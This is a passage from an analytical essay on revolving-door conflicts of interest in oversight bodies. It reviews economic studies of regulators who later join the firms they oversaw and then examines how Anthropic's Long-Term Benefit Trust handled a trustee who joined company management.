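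The government was not satisfied either, and in March 2012 it cancelled its request for bids to run the system because no bidder had met its requirements, which included a robust company-wide policy on conflicts of interest (The New York Times, 2012). The 2011 employment ban covered only board members, and moves into the industry continued. Akram Atallah, formerly ICANN's second-ranking executive, went on to run the domain company Donuts. A decade later, Domain Incite had stopped keeping track of moves by less senior people because there were so many, according to its *10 Years Ago… new gTLDs, ICANN pay, DNS abuse and ethics*. The issue is still relevant because ICANN is preparing another round of new domains and approved the standard contract for it in March 2026, according to CADE's *ICANN board approves standard contract for new domain registries in 2026 round* (2026).

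### Wikimedia and Mozilla

María Sefidari chaired the board of the Wikimedia Foundation until June 2021, when she gave up the post to become a paid consultant to the foundation. Her move is closer to that of an overseer who joins management than Dengate Thrush's was. He joined a company that needed ICANN's approval, so his case resembles a regulator's move into industry.

A charity's board supervises its chief executive, and the chief executive's staff normally award consulting contracts. A chair who becomes a consultant therefore moves from judging the executives to depending on them for work. Sefidari knew the foundation and its volunteers well, which is a fair reason to want her advice. Section 4958 would have limited her fee to a reasonable amount, because she had been a voting board member within the previous five years, but it would not have required a gap between the two roles. A limit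 on paid directors like California's would not have applied, since she had left the board.

The Mozilla Foundation, a charity, owns the Mozilla Corporation, which makes the Firefox browser. In February 2024 Laura Chambers, who sat on the corporation's board and not the foundation's, replaced Mitchell Baker as the corporation's chief executive on an interim basis. She was due to serve until the end of that year, but a permanent successor did not take over until December 2025.

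The usual argument for exempting interim posts is that a company may need a leader at once. Mozilla's foundation could also still oversee Chambers, since her seat on the corporation's board had not made her one of the foundation's own overseers. But an interim post can last much longer than planned. Nasdaq's exemption for interim executives ends after a year, and although Mozilla is not a listed company, its experience suggests why a time limit is useful. Without one, a board could call an appointment interim to avoid a rule on permanent appointments.

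### Foundations that own companies

Foundations control several of Denmark's largest companies, including the brewer Carlsberg and the drug maker Novo Nordisk. These foundations have no owners, and their boards must follow the purposes in their charters, which typically include keeping the company going and giving money to good causes. Foundations have controlled some companies for generations, which provides a longer record than any AI company can offer.

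Denmark's recommendations on foundation governance advise that members of a foundation's board should not also sit on the board or in the management of its subsidiaries, except where the subsidiary is a wholly owned holding company. A foundation may depart from this advice if it explains why. The reason for the separation is that the foundation's board has to decide whether the company's directors are doing well, and a person on both boards would be judging their own work.

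The Novo Nordisk Foundation holds about 77% of Novo Nordisk's votes through a holding company, but only about 28% of its share capital. By the autumn of 2025, the company had lost ground to its American rival Eli Lilly in obesity drugs, and its share price had fallen steeply. On October 21, Novo Nordisk announced that its chair, Helge Lund, and six other directors would leave because they could not agree with the foundation on the board's future make-up. Lund's board had wanted to add some new skills while keeping continuity, but the foundation wanted a larger change. On November 14, shareholders elected the foundation's chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, to chair the company as well.

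Supporters of the change could point to Sørensen's experience as Novo Nordisk's chief executive until the end of 2016. The foundation believed the old board had been too slow to respond to changes in the American market. Supporters could also argue that an owner with 77% of the votes can replace the directors whenever it likes, so putting its own chair in charge at least makes clear who is responsible for the results. A foundation that keeps its distance may learn of trouble late and from the managers it is supposed to assess.

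The argument against the overlap is that it removed a layer of oversight. Other investors, who had supplied most of the capital, lost the independent directors who might have resisted the foundation. If Sørensen's strategy fails, the foundation's board will have to decide whether to replace its own chair. He could recuse himself from that decision, but recusing himself from everything involving the company would keep him out of much of the foundation's work, because the company is its most important holding. His past as chief executive is also a problem, because some of the managers and policies he now oversees may date from his own tenure.

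The foundation, not the company's executives, chose Sørensen, and he became a non-executive chair rather than a manager. So he had little reason to be lenient toward the executives before his appointment, and his arrival probably made their position less comfortable. When management hires an overseer, the main worry is how the overseer behaved before the move. At Novo Nordisk the greater risk comes afterwards, while one person leads both the company's board and the body that can dismiss it.

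## What studies show about overseers who later join those they oversaw

Too few trustees have joined the companies they oversaw for anyone to study them statistically. Economists have instead studied credit analysts, patent examiners, government lawyers and auditors, whose decisions are recorded and who often take jobs with organisations they used to judge. Their results help assess the assumption, in the earlier example of the $20 million job, that leniency raised an overseer's chance of getting the job by five percentage points.

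The leniency hypothesis is that overseers go easy on an organisation that might hire them, because its managers will remember a favour or at least hold no grudge. The skill-signalling hypothesis is that the hope of a job makes overseers stricter, because demanding work teaches them more about the field and shows employers how able they are. Much depends on what the employer wants. A law firm that needs someone to fight the government in court will want a formidable opponent, while a company that wants to be left alone has less use for one. Both hypotheses can also be true of the same person, who may be strict in general but lenient towards one likely employer.

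Comparing overseers who left with those who stayed isn't enough, because those who left may have been more generous or more able from the start. The better studies compare how an overseer treated her future employer with how she treated everyone else she oversaw, or with how someone else judged the same employer.

### Evidence of leniency

The most detailed evidence comes from the US Patent and Trademark Office. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture*, linked just over a million patent applications to the examiners who decided them, and then to the law firms that later hired some of those examiners. These firms file applications for inventors and pay much more than the government. The office assigns applications roughly at random within small specialist groups, so an examiner cannot choose easy cases from a favoured firm. Supervisors must review junior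 examiners' decisions but mostly approve them with little scrutiny.

Patent examiners granted 12.6% to 17.6% more patents to firms that later hired them, or 8.5 to 11.9 extra patents per hundred applications. The lower figures come from a stricter comparison that adjusts for how generous each examiner generally was and how often each firm usually succeeded.

An examiner might still have approved a firm's applications and later joined it for some innocent reason, such as admiring its work. Tabakovic and Wollmann ran several further tests:

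- Examiners also favoured firms that never hired them but had offices in the same ZIP code as the firm that did. In the stricter comparison these neighbours received about five extra patents per hundred applications.
- The favour to future employers averaged 7.4 percentage points in years of weak private sector job growth and 16 points in years of strong growth.
- Examiners who later left for law firms granted more patents to firms near their old universities, where they were more likely to end up working. Examiners who stayed at the patent office showed no such pattern.

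The extra patents also seem to have been worse. Patents granted to future employers received 21% to 27% fewer citations from later patents, a common but rough measure of quality.

These results are hard to explain without some leniency, but they don't show that anyone made a deal. Tabakovic and Wollmann think a tacit understanding, or reluctance to annoy a possible future employer, could produce the same results. They also found that patents granted by examiners who later left received 6% to 9% more citations overall than those granted by their colleagues. These examiners may have done better work than average except when a possible employer was involved.

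Credit analysts show a similar but smaller effect. They work for rating agencies, which grade how likely borrowers are to repay their debts, and they sometimes leave to join a company they have rated. *Revolving doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) compared the ratings from the departing analysts' agencies with those from other agencies. A real improvement in a company's finances should lead all the agencies to rate it more favourably, so it is a poor explanation for a more favourable rating from the departing analyst's agency alone.

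Analysts inflated the ratings of their future employers before they moved. Market measures of the companies' credit quality suggest that the inflated ratings also became less informative. The effect was modest. Tabakovic and Wollmann put it at roughly 10% of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely ratings vary). Unlike the patent examiners, the analysts did not also favour other companies they rated. The study identifies analysts by the jobs they eventually took, so it cannot show how analysts who hoped for a job but never got one behaved.

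### Evidence of harder work

The main evidence on the other side concerns SEC trial lawyers, who often leave to defend the kind of companies they used to sue. In *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes*, deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014) traced 336 lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007. About 31% of them later joined private law firms. The researchers judged how tough the lawyers were by the damages the SEC collected, whether the case also led to criminal proceedings, and whether the lawyers charged the chief executive personally.

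SEC lawyers who left for private firms had won larger damages than their colleagues in cases that involved damages, but otherwise differed little from them. The result is clearer for those who joined firms that specialise in defending clients against the SEC. These lawyers had the most to gain from pleasing such firms, but were apparently tougher on the firms' clients. Compared with lawyers who joined a firm with a middling amount of this work, those who joined a firm with more of it than three-quarters of firms had won 28% higher damages. Their cases were also 6.8% more likely to involve criminal proceedings and 7.4% more likely to involve charges against the chief executive.

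However, enforcement was weaker on a few measures when SEC lawyers who later joined specialist firms worked in Washington, close to the agency's leaders, or when their new firms already employed many former SEC staff. Those firms may have hired these lawyers for their connections as well as their legal skill.

A larger problem is that the data begin only after the SEC has decided to sue. A lawyer who wanted to please a future employer could do more for it by dropping an investigation than by asking for lower damages later, and the SEC does not release the names of those it investigated but never charged. Michael Smallberg of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, raised a related objection in The New York Times' *Study Casts Doubt Revolving Door Hurts SEC*, saying his group had found contacts between current and former SEC employees long before cases reached litigation. deHaan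 and colleagues acknowledge the gap. They also found no sign of leniency in cases with heavy press coverage, which the SEC would have found hard to drop. This reduces the concern a little, but Cox and Thomas (2019), in *Revolving Elites*, still judged the research on SEC staff inconclusive.

The gap is especially awkward for anyone interested in trustees, whose leniency would also consist mostly of things left undone.

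In *The Job Rating Game*, Kempf (2019) found signs of both hypotheses at the rating agency Moody's. She followed 245 analysts who issued 24,406 ratings of securitised debt (bundles of loans such as mortgages) between 2000 and 2009. Investment banks put these deals together and also hired some of the analysts. About 27% of the analysts later joined a prestigious bank whose deals Moody's rated, and 13% joined one whose deals they had rated themselves. Kempf measured each rating's accuracy by how much a separate team at Moody's later had to correct it.

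The banks preferred accurate analysts. An analyst one standard deviation more accurate than colleagues rating similar products was 78% more likely to get a job at one of these banks, a difference of 5.5 percentage points. Skill alone could explain this, since good analysts may be both more accurate and more employable. Kempf therefore examined how the same analyst's accuracy changed with their job prospects, for instance when banks suddenly wanted more staff. When the likelihood of a bank job rose by one standard deviation, accuracy improved by 38% to 44%, which suggests that the hope of a job made analysts work harder.

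But Kempf also found that an analyst who was optimistic about a bank's deal was more likely to get a job at that bank, even though optimism did not improve job prospects in general. According to ProMarket, she found that analysts who left generally performed no worse than others when rating their future employers' securities. The exception was their last year at Moody's, when they were most likely to know where they were going and their performance on those securities began to deteriorate.

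One weakness of the study is that it measures each analyst against colleagues at the same agency. If the whole agency was too generous to banks during the mortgage boom, as many people concluded after the 2008 crisis, even its most accurate analyst may have been too generous.

The findings on both sides are reasonably consistent. Evidence that overseers work harder mostly concerns the general standard of their work, which many employers can observe and reward, while evidence of leniency mostly concerns their treatment of one employer, often shortly before they join it. An overseer who wants a career in an industry may have good reason to be strict, but this reason weakens once she has a particular job in mind.

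### After the move

An overseer's former colleagues may also find it hard to judge her once she works for the organisation they check. The best-known evidence comes from auditing. In *Former audit partners and abnormal accruals*, Menon and Williams (2004) examined companies in 1998 and 1999, some of which employed a former partner of their current audit firm as an officer or director. Accruals are entries for income or costs that a company records before or after the cash changes hands. Because they require judgement, a company can use them to inflate its profits. Researchers call accruals abnormal when they differ from what a company's sales and assets would predict.

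Companies with a former audit partner reported larger abnormal accruals than other companies, after the researchers controlled for other likely causes. The auditors may have trusted their former colleague too much or hesitated to challenge them. But abnormal accruals are not proof of manipulation, since an unusual business may have them for good reasons. Companies with aggressive accounting may also be more eager to hire people who know how their auditor thinks. Some later studies of chief financial officers who came from the company's own auditor found no such link.

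The former partner's new role seems to matter. UC Davis Graduate School of Management's *Audit Committees Not Compromised by Big-Four Alumni* describes a study of 4,906 companies over nine years from 2004, after the Sarbanes-Oxley reforms. Companies whose audit committee included a former partner of their auditor were 21% less likely to misstate their results and 26% less likely to be late in reporting serious weaknesses in their financial controls. These former partners had moved into another oversight role, where their knowledge could help them check management. Menon and Williams's sample included people who had joined management as well as directors. The two studies also cover different periods, and the law changed in between, so the comparison is only suggestive.

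Companies can gain from hiring former overseers even when those overseers were not lenient in office. Emery and Faccio (2025), in *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies*, examined the careers of 420,153 people in top positions at 12,869 firms. Firms became more likely to win government contracts after appointing a former regulator who had left an agency within the past two years. Emery and Faccio attribute this to the regulator's knowledge. *How Firms, Bureaucrats, and Ministries Benefit from the Revolving Door* (2026), which uses data on the first job of every former civil servant in Japan, also found that companies benefited from hiring senior officials from elite economic ministries. Neither result shows how these officials behaved in office, but both suggest that fresh inside knowledge, which a former trustee would also bring, is valuable.

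Directors who become chief executives are the closest corporate parallel to a trustee who joins management. Umoh's *CEO hopefuls have a new rival for the top job* (2026) reports that 19 of the 168 new chief executives in the S&P 1500, an index of American companies of all sizes, came from their own company's board in 2025. One was Spencer Rascoff, who took over the dating company Match Group a year after joining its board. The total was the highest since 2020. In *Behind the CEO Moment* (2026), the executive search firm Spencer Stuart takes this as a sign that some companies had no successor ready.

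These appointments turn out much better when the board has planned them. Hoitash and Mkrtchyan (2018), in *Recruiting the CEO from the Board*, compared planned successions with those in which the board turned to a director as a quick fix. After unplanned appointments, share prices fell, company performance deteriorated and the new chief executives served shorter terms. Companies that had planned the move performed about as well as others. The researchers found no evidence that the companies making unplanned appointments were already in worse shape, although a board that needs a quick fix probably has other problems that are hard to measure.

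These results measure outcomes for stockholders. A director could have been lenient with the previous chief executive for years and then run the company profitably, and the appointment would count as a success in the study. The study also doesn't show whether the remaining directors watched their former colleague less closely. For a mission oversight body, lax oversight before or after the appointment matters more than the share price.

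### Whether restrictions work

If the hope of a job makes some overseers lenient, a rule that delays or forbids the job should make them stricter. Law and Long (2012), in *What Do Revolving-Door Laws Do?*, tested this on the commissioners who regulate electricity prices in American states. Between 1960 and 1996, many states adopted laws that restricted what public employees could do after leaving office. The laws covered officials generally and rarely mentioned electricity regulators, so states probably did not adopt them in response to electricity prices. Law and Long could therefore compare prices before and after each law with prices in states without one.

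Industrial customers paid between 5% and 9% less in the first four years after a law took effect. From the fifth year the difference was no longer statistically significant, and household and commercial prices showed no clear change at any point. Law and Long suggest that regulators eventually had to let utilities pass on rising costs, and that utilities may have found other ways to influence them, such as lobbying and campaign contributions. Price is a crude measure of leniency, since a regulator who keeps prices too low can leave a utility without money for repairs.

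The laws seem to have had a more lasting effect on who served. In a 2012 study, Law and Long traced 97 commissioners who left office between 1994 and 2005. Those whose states barred them from working on their old cases had served about three years less than the others, and were about 40 percentage points less likely to take a private sector job afterwards. Law and Long warn that the sample is small. In *Revolving door laws and state public utility commissioners* (2011), they also found that commissioners in states with such laws had less expertise. Evidence from state legislatures is similar. After revolving-door laws took effect, fewer new candidates ran for office and more incumbents faced no opponent.

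Federal pay records offer a more direct test of whether people care about these restrictions. Senior officials are banned from lobbying their old agency for one year if their base pay reaches a fixed level. *Closing the Revolving Door* (Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao, 2023) used records covering 22 million federal employees to see whether people deliberately stayed below that level. In 35 agencies, far more employees than expected earned just under it. The paper estimates that 31% of regulators in those agencies responded to the incentive, giving up about $11,000 in pay to do so. Some turned down promotions to stay under the threshold.

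Until 2013, SEC staff were exempt from the pay threshold that triggers the ban. Their salaries clustered below the threshold only after the exemption ended, and the ban is the most likely reason.

The ban restricts only lobbying, not employment, yet some officials accept lower pay to avoid it. A cooling-off rule can evidently reduce the value of a future job. But people will also rearrange their careers to stay outside the rule if they can, and Kalmenovitz and colleagues point out that a longer ban would give them more reason to do so.

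It is less clear whether those officials were also lenient. Agencies with clustering imposed 51% fewer paperwork regulations than others and were less likely to move new rules forward. However, these agencies also differ in other ways, including how freely they can act without White House review. Kalmenovitz and colleagues allowed for many such differences but acknowledge that clustering is not random. Fewer rules may also be a good thing, and they take no position on that.

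They then built a model, which estimated that abolishing the ban would raise leniency by 1.3% and recruitment by 0.1%. A different version of the research, summarised in Drexel LeBow's *Closing the Revolving Door*, puts the increase in leniency at almost 3% and in recruitment at 0.07%. The leniency estimate more than doubles between versions, so neither figure deserves much weight. But both versions imply that a one-year ban on contact deters very few people from public service, which is more encouraging than Law and Long's findings on commissioners.

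The design of the ban may explain part of the disagreement. Kempf argues that a broad ban on moving to investment banks would reduce analysts' effort more than a ban limited to banks whose deals they had recently rated, because analysts under the narrow ban could still impress all the other banks. *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025), which covers former regulators who joined large American companies, also argues against a single rule for everyone. It favors restrictions that vary with the agency a regulator left and the role he or she took.

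### From career officials to part-time trustees

Trustees who hope to join the company they oversee are probably lenient toward it, as the leniency findings suggest, but the size of the effect probably differs from what those studies found. The studies of patents and credit ratings that isolated a particular future employer found at least some favour toward it. Such a trustee oversees only the company she hopes to join, so she can't make up for leniency toward it by being strict with others.

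Skill-signalling is probably a weaker incentive for a trustee. Many possible employers can see a Moody's analyst's accuracy or the damages an SEC lawyer wins, but a trustee works mostly in private. Management, which the trustee oversees and might later work for, sees more of that work than anyone else outside the trust. The law firms that hired tough SEC lawyers wanted them to be tough on the SEC, not on the firms. An AI company might still prefer a strict trustee, because a reputation for independence would make the trustee more persuasive to governments and the public. That gives trustees a reason to build a reputation for strictness, but less reason to be strict in private.

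Differences in career, however, suggest that trustees may have less reason than patent examiners to be lenient in the hope of a job. Examiners typically join the patent office straight from university and leave after a few years for better pay. Trustees are often established academics, lawyers or former officials who already have money and a reputation to protect, and most may never consider working for the company. They also have one vote among several, while an examiner decides largely alone.

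Overseers' expectations of a later job with those they oversee can change. Patent examiners favoured their future employers about twice as much in years when private employers were hiring heavily. One trustee's move to a senior post could similarly raise the other trustees' expectations. A trustee who joins a fast-growing AI company could also gain much more income than an examiner who moves to a private employer. None of these studies tested how well-off, part-time overseers respond to such a prospect.

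A single trust casts too few votes to test whether trustees who hope for a job in management are more lenient. Suppose trustees normally support 67% of management's proposals, and a trustee who hopes for a job supports 75.5%, the same 8.5-point gap as in the stricter patent comparison. A researcher would need about 440 votes from each kind of trustee to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. A body that elects a few directors a year will not produce that many votes in several decades, so finding no sign of leniency in its record is very weak evidence that its members were not lenient.

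The evidence on the drawbacks of restrictions is the least applicable to AI lab oversight bodies. A law that limits private work after office can rule out many of the jobs a utility commissioner would naturally take next. A rule about one AI company would leave a law professor or a retired central banker with nearly all the work they might want, so it would probably deter few of them from serving. It would restrict an AI safety specialist more, because they have only a handful of frontier employers to choose from.

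## Anthropic's trust and the trustee who became an executive

Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar sat on Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust for about six and a half months before he joined the company's management. That record is far too short to analyze with the statistical methods economists have used to study patent examiners. But public documents show the order of events, which decisions fell within his term, and what outsiders still don't know.

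### From trustee to executive

When Anthropic (2026) announced on January 21, 2026 that Cuéllar had joined the Trust, he was president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a foreign policy research institute, and a former justice of the California Supreme Court. He had already said that he would leave Carnegie in July and return to Stanford University to lead a research centre and a scholarship programme, so his next job seemed settled.

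Two founding trustees, Kanika Bahl and Zachary Robinson, finished their terms at the same time, leaving three of the five seats filled. The remaining trustees were Cuéllar; Richard Fontaine, who heads the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank; and the chair, Neil Buddy Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. Until the economist Ben Bernanke joined in July, Cuéllar had one vote in three, so his independence mattered more than it would have on a full Trust.

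| Date in 2026 | Change | Trustees in office, out of five |
|---|---|---|
| January 21 | Cuéllar joins; Bahl and Robinson leave | 3 |
| July 9 | Bernanke joins | 4 |
| August 4 | Anthropic announces that Cuéllar has left | 3 |
| October 21 | Christopher Stubbs joins | 4 |

The Trust's main job is to choose directors. On February 13, Anthropic (2026) announced that Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors who had also worked in the first Trump White House, had joined the board. The company did not say that the Trust chose him, but loops concluded by elimination that it must have. Cuéllar had been a trustee for 23 days by then, so the other trustees had probably done most of the search before he arrived.

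Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug maker Novartis, also held one of the Trust's board seats by early October. loops does not give the date of his appointment, so it is unclear whether Cuéllar voted on it. Jay Kreps resigned from another of those seats in May. During the rest of Cuéllar's term, the Trust appointed Bernanke but did not replace Kreps.

Trustees also advise the company's leaders, and Anthropic was preparing its share sale while Cuéllar was a trustee. Investors valued the company at $965 billion in May, and in June it confidentially filed a draft registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission, as Kahn reported. Anthropic's announcements do not describe what advice the trustees gave about the sale or the new voting rights that came with it.

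On August 4, Anthropic announced Cuéllar's new job leading its policy work and government relations. He reports to the president, Daniela Amodei. By September 29, *Who is Tino Cuéllar* (Pho, 2026) had described him as the company's "global face".

Management hired Cuéllar for much the same expertise that had made him a good choice for the Trust. In January, Shah had said that the Trust needed leaders who understood AI's part in competition between nations. The overlap supports the argument that a company will often want to employ the people best suited to overseeing it. An executive who read the January announcement could also have seen him as a possible colleague from the start, though there is no evidence that anyone did.

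### What outsiders still don't know

Anthropic's August announcement included three sentences about the Trust. In them, Anthropic said that Cuéllar had been a trustee since January, that he had stepped down to join the company, and that the Trust would choose a successor under its normal process. The announcement doesn't include the date of his resignation or any mention of job talks, recusal or a waiting period.

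Anthropic still listed him as a trustee when it announced Bernanke's appointment on July 9, so he resigned within the next 26 days. Companies usually take longer than that to recruit a senior executive, so it is fairly likely that the talks began while he was a trustee. But he could have resigned on July 10 and discussed the job afterwards. He could also have told Shah about the first conversation the day it happened and stayed out of all the Trust's work from then on.

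Cuéllar was working for Anthropic by the time Pho's profile appeared, 82 days after the Bernanke announcement. If any cooling-off rule applied to him, it lasted less than twelve weeks or somebody waived it. A one-year wait, like the one for senior bank examiners, would have kept him from taking the job until the summer of 2027.

The known facts are consistent with an entirely proper move. Liddell joined the board early in Cuéllar's term, so the job Cuéllar took in August is unlikely to have influenced the choice of Liddell. The Trust left Kreps's seat empty for at least two months after Cuéllar had gone, so his presence does not explain the delay. Cuéllar's plan to return to Stanford also suggests that he did not join the Trust as a route into the company, though his plan evidently changed.

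To judge how well the Trust handled the conflict, an outsider would need some fairly dull information:

- when Cuéllar and Anthropic first discussed the job, and who raised it;
- when he told the other trustees;
- which papers, meetings and votes he missed as a result;
- whether anyone outside management approved the move;
- when his resignation took effect.

Companies rarely publish such details about a new executive, so their absence is not a sign of misconduct. But without them, the public has to take the Trust's handling of the matter on faith. In the foreword to Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026), an annual account of how the company is serving its mission, Amodei wrote of the company's progress that she "wouldn't expect anyone to take that on faith". The report ends with a commentary from the Trust, which would be a natural place to record how trustees dealt with conflicts of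 interest.

The announcement also omits his pay. A trustee may not own shares in Anthropic, but an executive may, and companies about to list usually pay their senior staff partly in shares. Anthropic's value went from $965 billion in May to the $1.5 trillion that Reuters expected in late October, in an article KSL carried as *Who controls powerful AI?*. Any shares granted in August could have gained a great deal within months.

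### The terms of the Trust

In August, outsiders also could not check whether the Trust's own rules allowed the move, because the trust agreement was private. As late as October 7, loops complained about this and called on Anthropic to publish both the agreement and a separate voting agreement that might bind the Trust in its choice of directors. Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Anthropic filed the trust agreement on October 26 as Exhibit 99.1 to its registration statement, with an agreement among the founders as Exhibit 99.2. The filing came 83 days after the announcement of Cuéllar's new job.

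The table brings together the main terms, as the company, its former outside lawyers and loops have described them.

| Subject | Terms |
|---|---|
| Eligibility | Financially disinterested people with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise |
| Financial interest | No equity in Anthropic and no share of its profits |
| Pay | Compensation only for time and service |
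| Length of term | One year, apparently renewable, since Bahl and Robinson served from 2023 to January 2026 |
| Selection and vacancies | The existing trustees choose new ones, in consultation with the company |
| Removal of directors | The Trust can generally remove the directors it elects |
| Amendment | By agreement between trustees and stockholders, or by a large enough majority of stockholders alone |

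A restriction on later employment could appear in the trust agreement, in a separate contract with each trustee or in the company's hiring policy. When Anthropic announced Cuéllar's move, it did not mention any such restriction or a waiver of one.

Anthropic does have a rule for some job changes. It created a class of voting stock for its employees, and Rijo reports that those who leave for a rival lose it. The rule protects the company from people who might vote in a competitor's interest. A rule for trustees would have to address loyalty to Anthropic's own management, which the company has less reason to worry about.

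Anthropic's conditions for independence, like the stock exchange tests, cover only a trustee's present finances. Cuéllar could have met all of them until the day he resigned, even if he had spent the previous month negotiating a salary with Anthropic.

Overseeing Anthropic can be close to working for it. When the company announced Bernanke's appointment as a trustee, it said he would also lend his insight to its economic research. His advice is probably useful, and he may only comment on drafts. But a trustee who helps with a company's research is partly acting as its adviser, and gets to know the managers who might one day offer more work. Anthropic did not say whether it would pay him separately for his help with the research.

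The rules on amendment matter because they determine who could weaken the Trust. In 2023, Morley and colleagues described three ways to change the agreement:

- The trustees and the stockholders both consent.
- The trustees and the company's directors both consent, but only until the Trust gains the power to elect a majority of the board.
- A supermajority of stockholders votes for the change, with or without the trustees' consent. The majority required grows over time.

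Morley and colleagues called the stockholders' power to act alone a kind of failsafe that protects investors if the trustees go badly wrong. They expected the rising threshold to make the Trust harder to override as Anthropic's technology became more powerful.

The share sale changes how these provisions would work, if the filed agreement keeps them. The Trust now has the right to elect a majority of the board, so the directors can no longer approve a change in place of the stockholders. Since the sale, the founders have held 50.1% of the general stockholder vote. If the agreement counts votes in the same way and requires a simple majority when the trustees consent, the founders could provide the stockholders' approval by themselves. Only the trustees could then stop them from weakening the Trust. A trustee who hoped to work for the founders would be a poor check on them, particularly when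 the Trust has only three members.

If the trustees refused, the founders would need votes from other stockholders to override the Trust. At a hypothetical threshold of 75%, they would need another 24.9 percentage points, about half of the votes they do not hold. At any threshold above 49.9%, the other stockholders could not override the Trust without the founders, so a failsafe written to protect investors from the trustees would work only with the founders' agreement.

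### The empty seats

Stubbs filled one of the Trust's two empty seats in October, but Cuéllar's seat stayed open. Going by the announced arrivals and departures, the Trust has not had five members since December 2023.

Stubbs also had a prior tie to Anthropic. Until October he was the senior adviser on generative AI to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences, where he helped obtain access to AI models, including Anthropic's Claude, for its members. He joined the Trust less than three weeks after the dean announced Stubbs was stepping down, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Former Harvard AI Adviser Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust Weeks After Stepping Down* (2026). He remains on the faculty's committee on generative AI.

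Stubbs's position is much less worrying than a trustee's hope of a job. Harvard is a customer, so he used to be on the buyer's side in relation to Anthropic, and a customer's adviser has good reason to ask hard questions about a product. Harvard's spending on Claude must also be tiny compared with either organisation's revenue. The risk is that he favours Anthropic when the faculty committee compares AI suppliers, which would be more of a problem for Harvard than for the Trust. The simple solution is for him to stay out of those discussions.

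An empty seat on the company's board had more direct effects. Six directors remained after Kreps left. The Trust had chosen three of them: Liddell, Narasimhan and the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings. Common stockholders had elected Dario and Daniela Amodei, and investors with preferred shares had elected Yasmin Razavi. Dario Amodei, as chief executive, could break a tie.

If in September the three directors chosen by the Trust had wanted to delay the release of a new model and the other three had wanted to go ahead, Amodei could have broken the tie in favour of release. A fourth director who shared the Trust's concerns would have made the vote four to three for delay. Amodei's conflict of interest would have stopped him from breaking a tie over his own dismissal, but a tied motion normally fails, so he would have kept his job anyway.

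No such vote is on record, and directors don't always side with the people who elected them. Razavi could have voted for a delay, and Liddell or Hastings could have voted against one. The Trust could also have ended the problem at any time by filling the seat. The trustees may not have been worried about losing a vote, or they may have preferred a careful search to a quick appointment. Still, the vacancy lasted more than four months, and in that time the company amended its charter to prepare for the sale.

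Cuéllar's departure probably made this vacancy harder to fill. The three remaining trustees, who all had other jobs or commitments, also had to look for two new trustees. Part-time overseers can manage one search fairly easily, but three at once is difficult.

### Matheny, Christiano and Kreps

Cuéllar's departure was unusual compared with three earlier departures from Anthropic's oversight. Jason Matheny, one of the first five trustees, also headed the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advises governments on AI policy. He left in December 2023 to prevent possible conflicts of interest with RAND's policy work.

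Paul Christiano's move to the US government's AI Safety Institute in April 2024 raised a different worry, that he would favour Anthropic in his new job, but government ethics rules covered that risk.

Kreps, a co-founder of the data software company Confluent, was a director and not a trustee. He announced in May 2026 that he had stepped down after two years. loops presumes the reason was a conflict of interest but does not identify one, and he may simply have wanted to leave.

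In the other cases where the reason is known, the trustee's competing loyalty was to an organization outside Anthropic. Matheny had a duty to RAND, and Christiano was about to take on one to the government. Cuéllar's new loyalty was to the managers whom the Trust exists to check. He may have been as careful as Matheny, if he resigned before any serious talks began, but the public record does not show whether he did.

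The departures also left the trust without anyone who, like Christiano, had spent a career on AI safety research. Shah comes from global health, Fontaine from national security, Bernanke from economics and Stubbs from physics. They may be very good judges of people and institutions, and they can ask specialists for advice. But many of those specialists work for Anthropic, so the trustees depend partly on management's experts to tell them whether management is being careful.

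### Disputes over the Trust's power

How much harm a conflicted trustee could do depends on how much power the Trust really has, and people who study it disagree about this. Anthropic said in its registration statement that it created the Trust to help ensure that the company responsibly balances profit against its public purpose. Morley and colleagues more modestly described the arrangement as an experiment.

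Some critics think the Trust is too weak. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an essay from the website AI Lab Watch, argued that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish it. The essay noted that Anthropic had not published the details or shown that the Trust could do anything the stockholders disliked. The filing of the trust agreement has since resolved the complaint about secrecy, but not the worry about an override, which Morley and colleagues had confirmed was part of the design.

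loops found no provision in the company's charter before the sale that let other stockholders override the Trust. Under that charter, they could turn its special shares into ordinary ones only with its consent. This is some protection, but it means that any power to dismantle the Trust had to come from the trust agreement itself, which was private at the time.

The founders' votes have made the argument more pressing. Mowshowitz concluded from the filing that the founders will largely run Anthropic indefinitely. Employees hold special stock that carries votes on only a few matters, and they could presumably use it to help the founders overrule the Trust. Mowshowitz also described the Trust as a good governance body and "not an AI safety body". On this view, the trustees can ensure that the board is competent and honest, but are unlikely to stop a dangerous project that the founders want.

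The founders also gained from the sale because investors with preferred shares lost the right to elect their own director. Every board seat now depends on either the trustees or the founders, who control the general vote for the three directors whom the Trust does not elect. Many of Anthropic's strategic business partners hold shares with no vote. Dario Amodei also votes the shares of two charities under irrevocable proxies, according to Rijo.

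People who speak for investors have nearly the opposite complaint. Bilanz called the Trust opaque, and critics cited by Kahn said the Trust and the founders' votes would together leave public stockholders little say over the company's direction. Both sets of critics can be right, since the structure gives outside investors very little power and the Trust could still prove weak against the founders.

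There are also reasons to think the Trust's power is real. Reuters reported that the board's safety and risk committee consists of Narasimhan and Liddell, both of whom the Trust elected. Hastings, whom the Trust also chose, is the lead independent director. To hide a safety problem from the board, management would have to conceal it from directors it did not choose. The founders may also be reluctant to override the Trust publicly, since Anthropic presents it to customers, employees and governments as evidence that the company takes its mission seriously.

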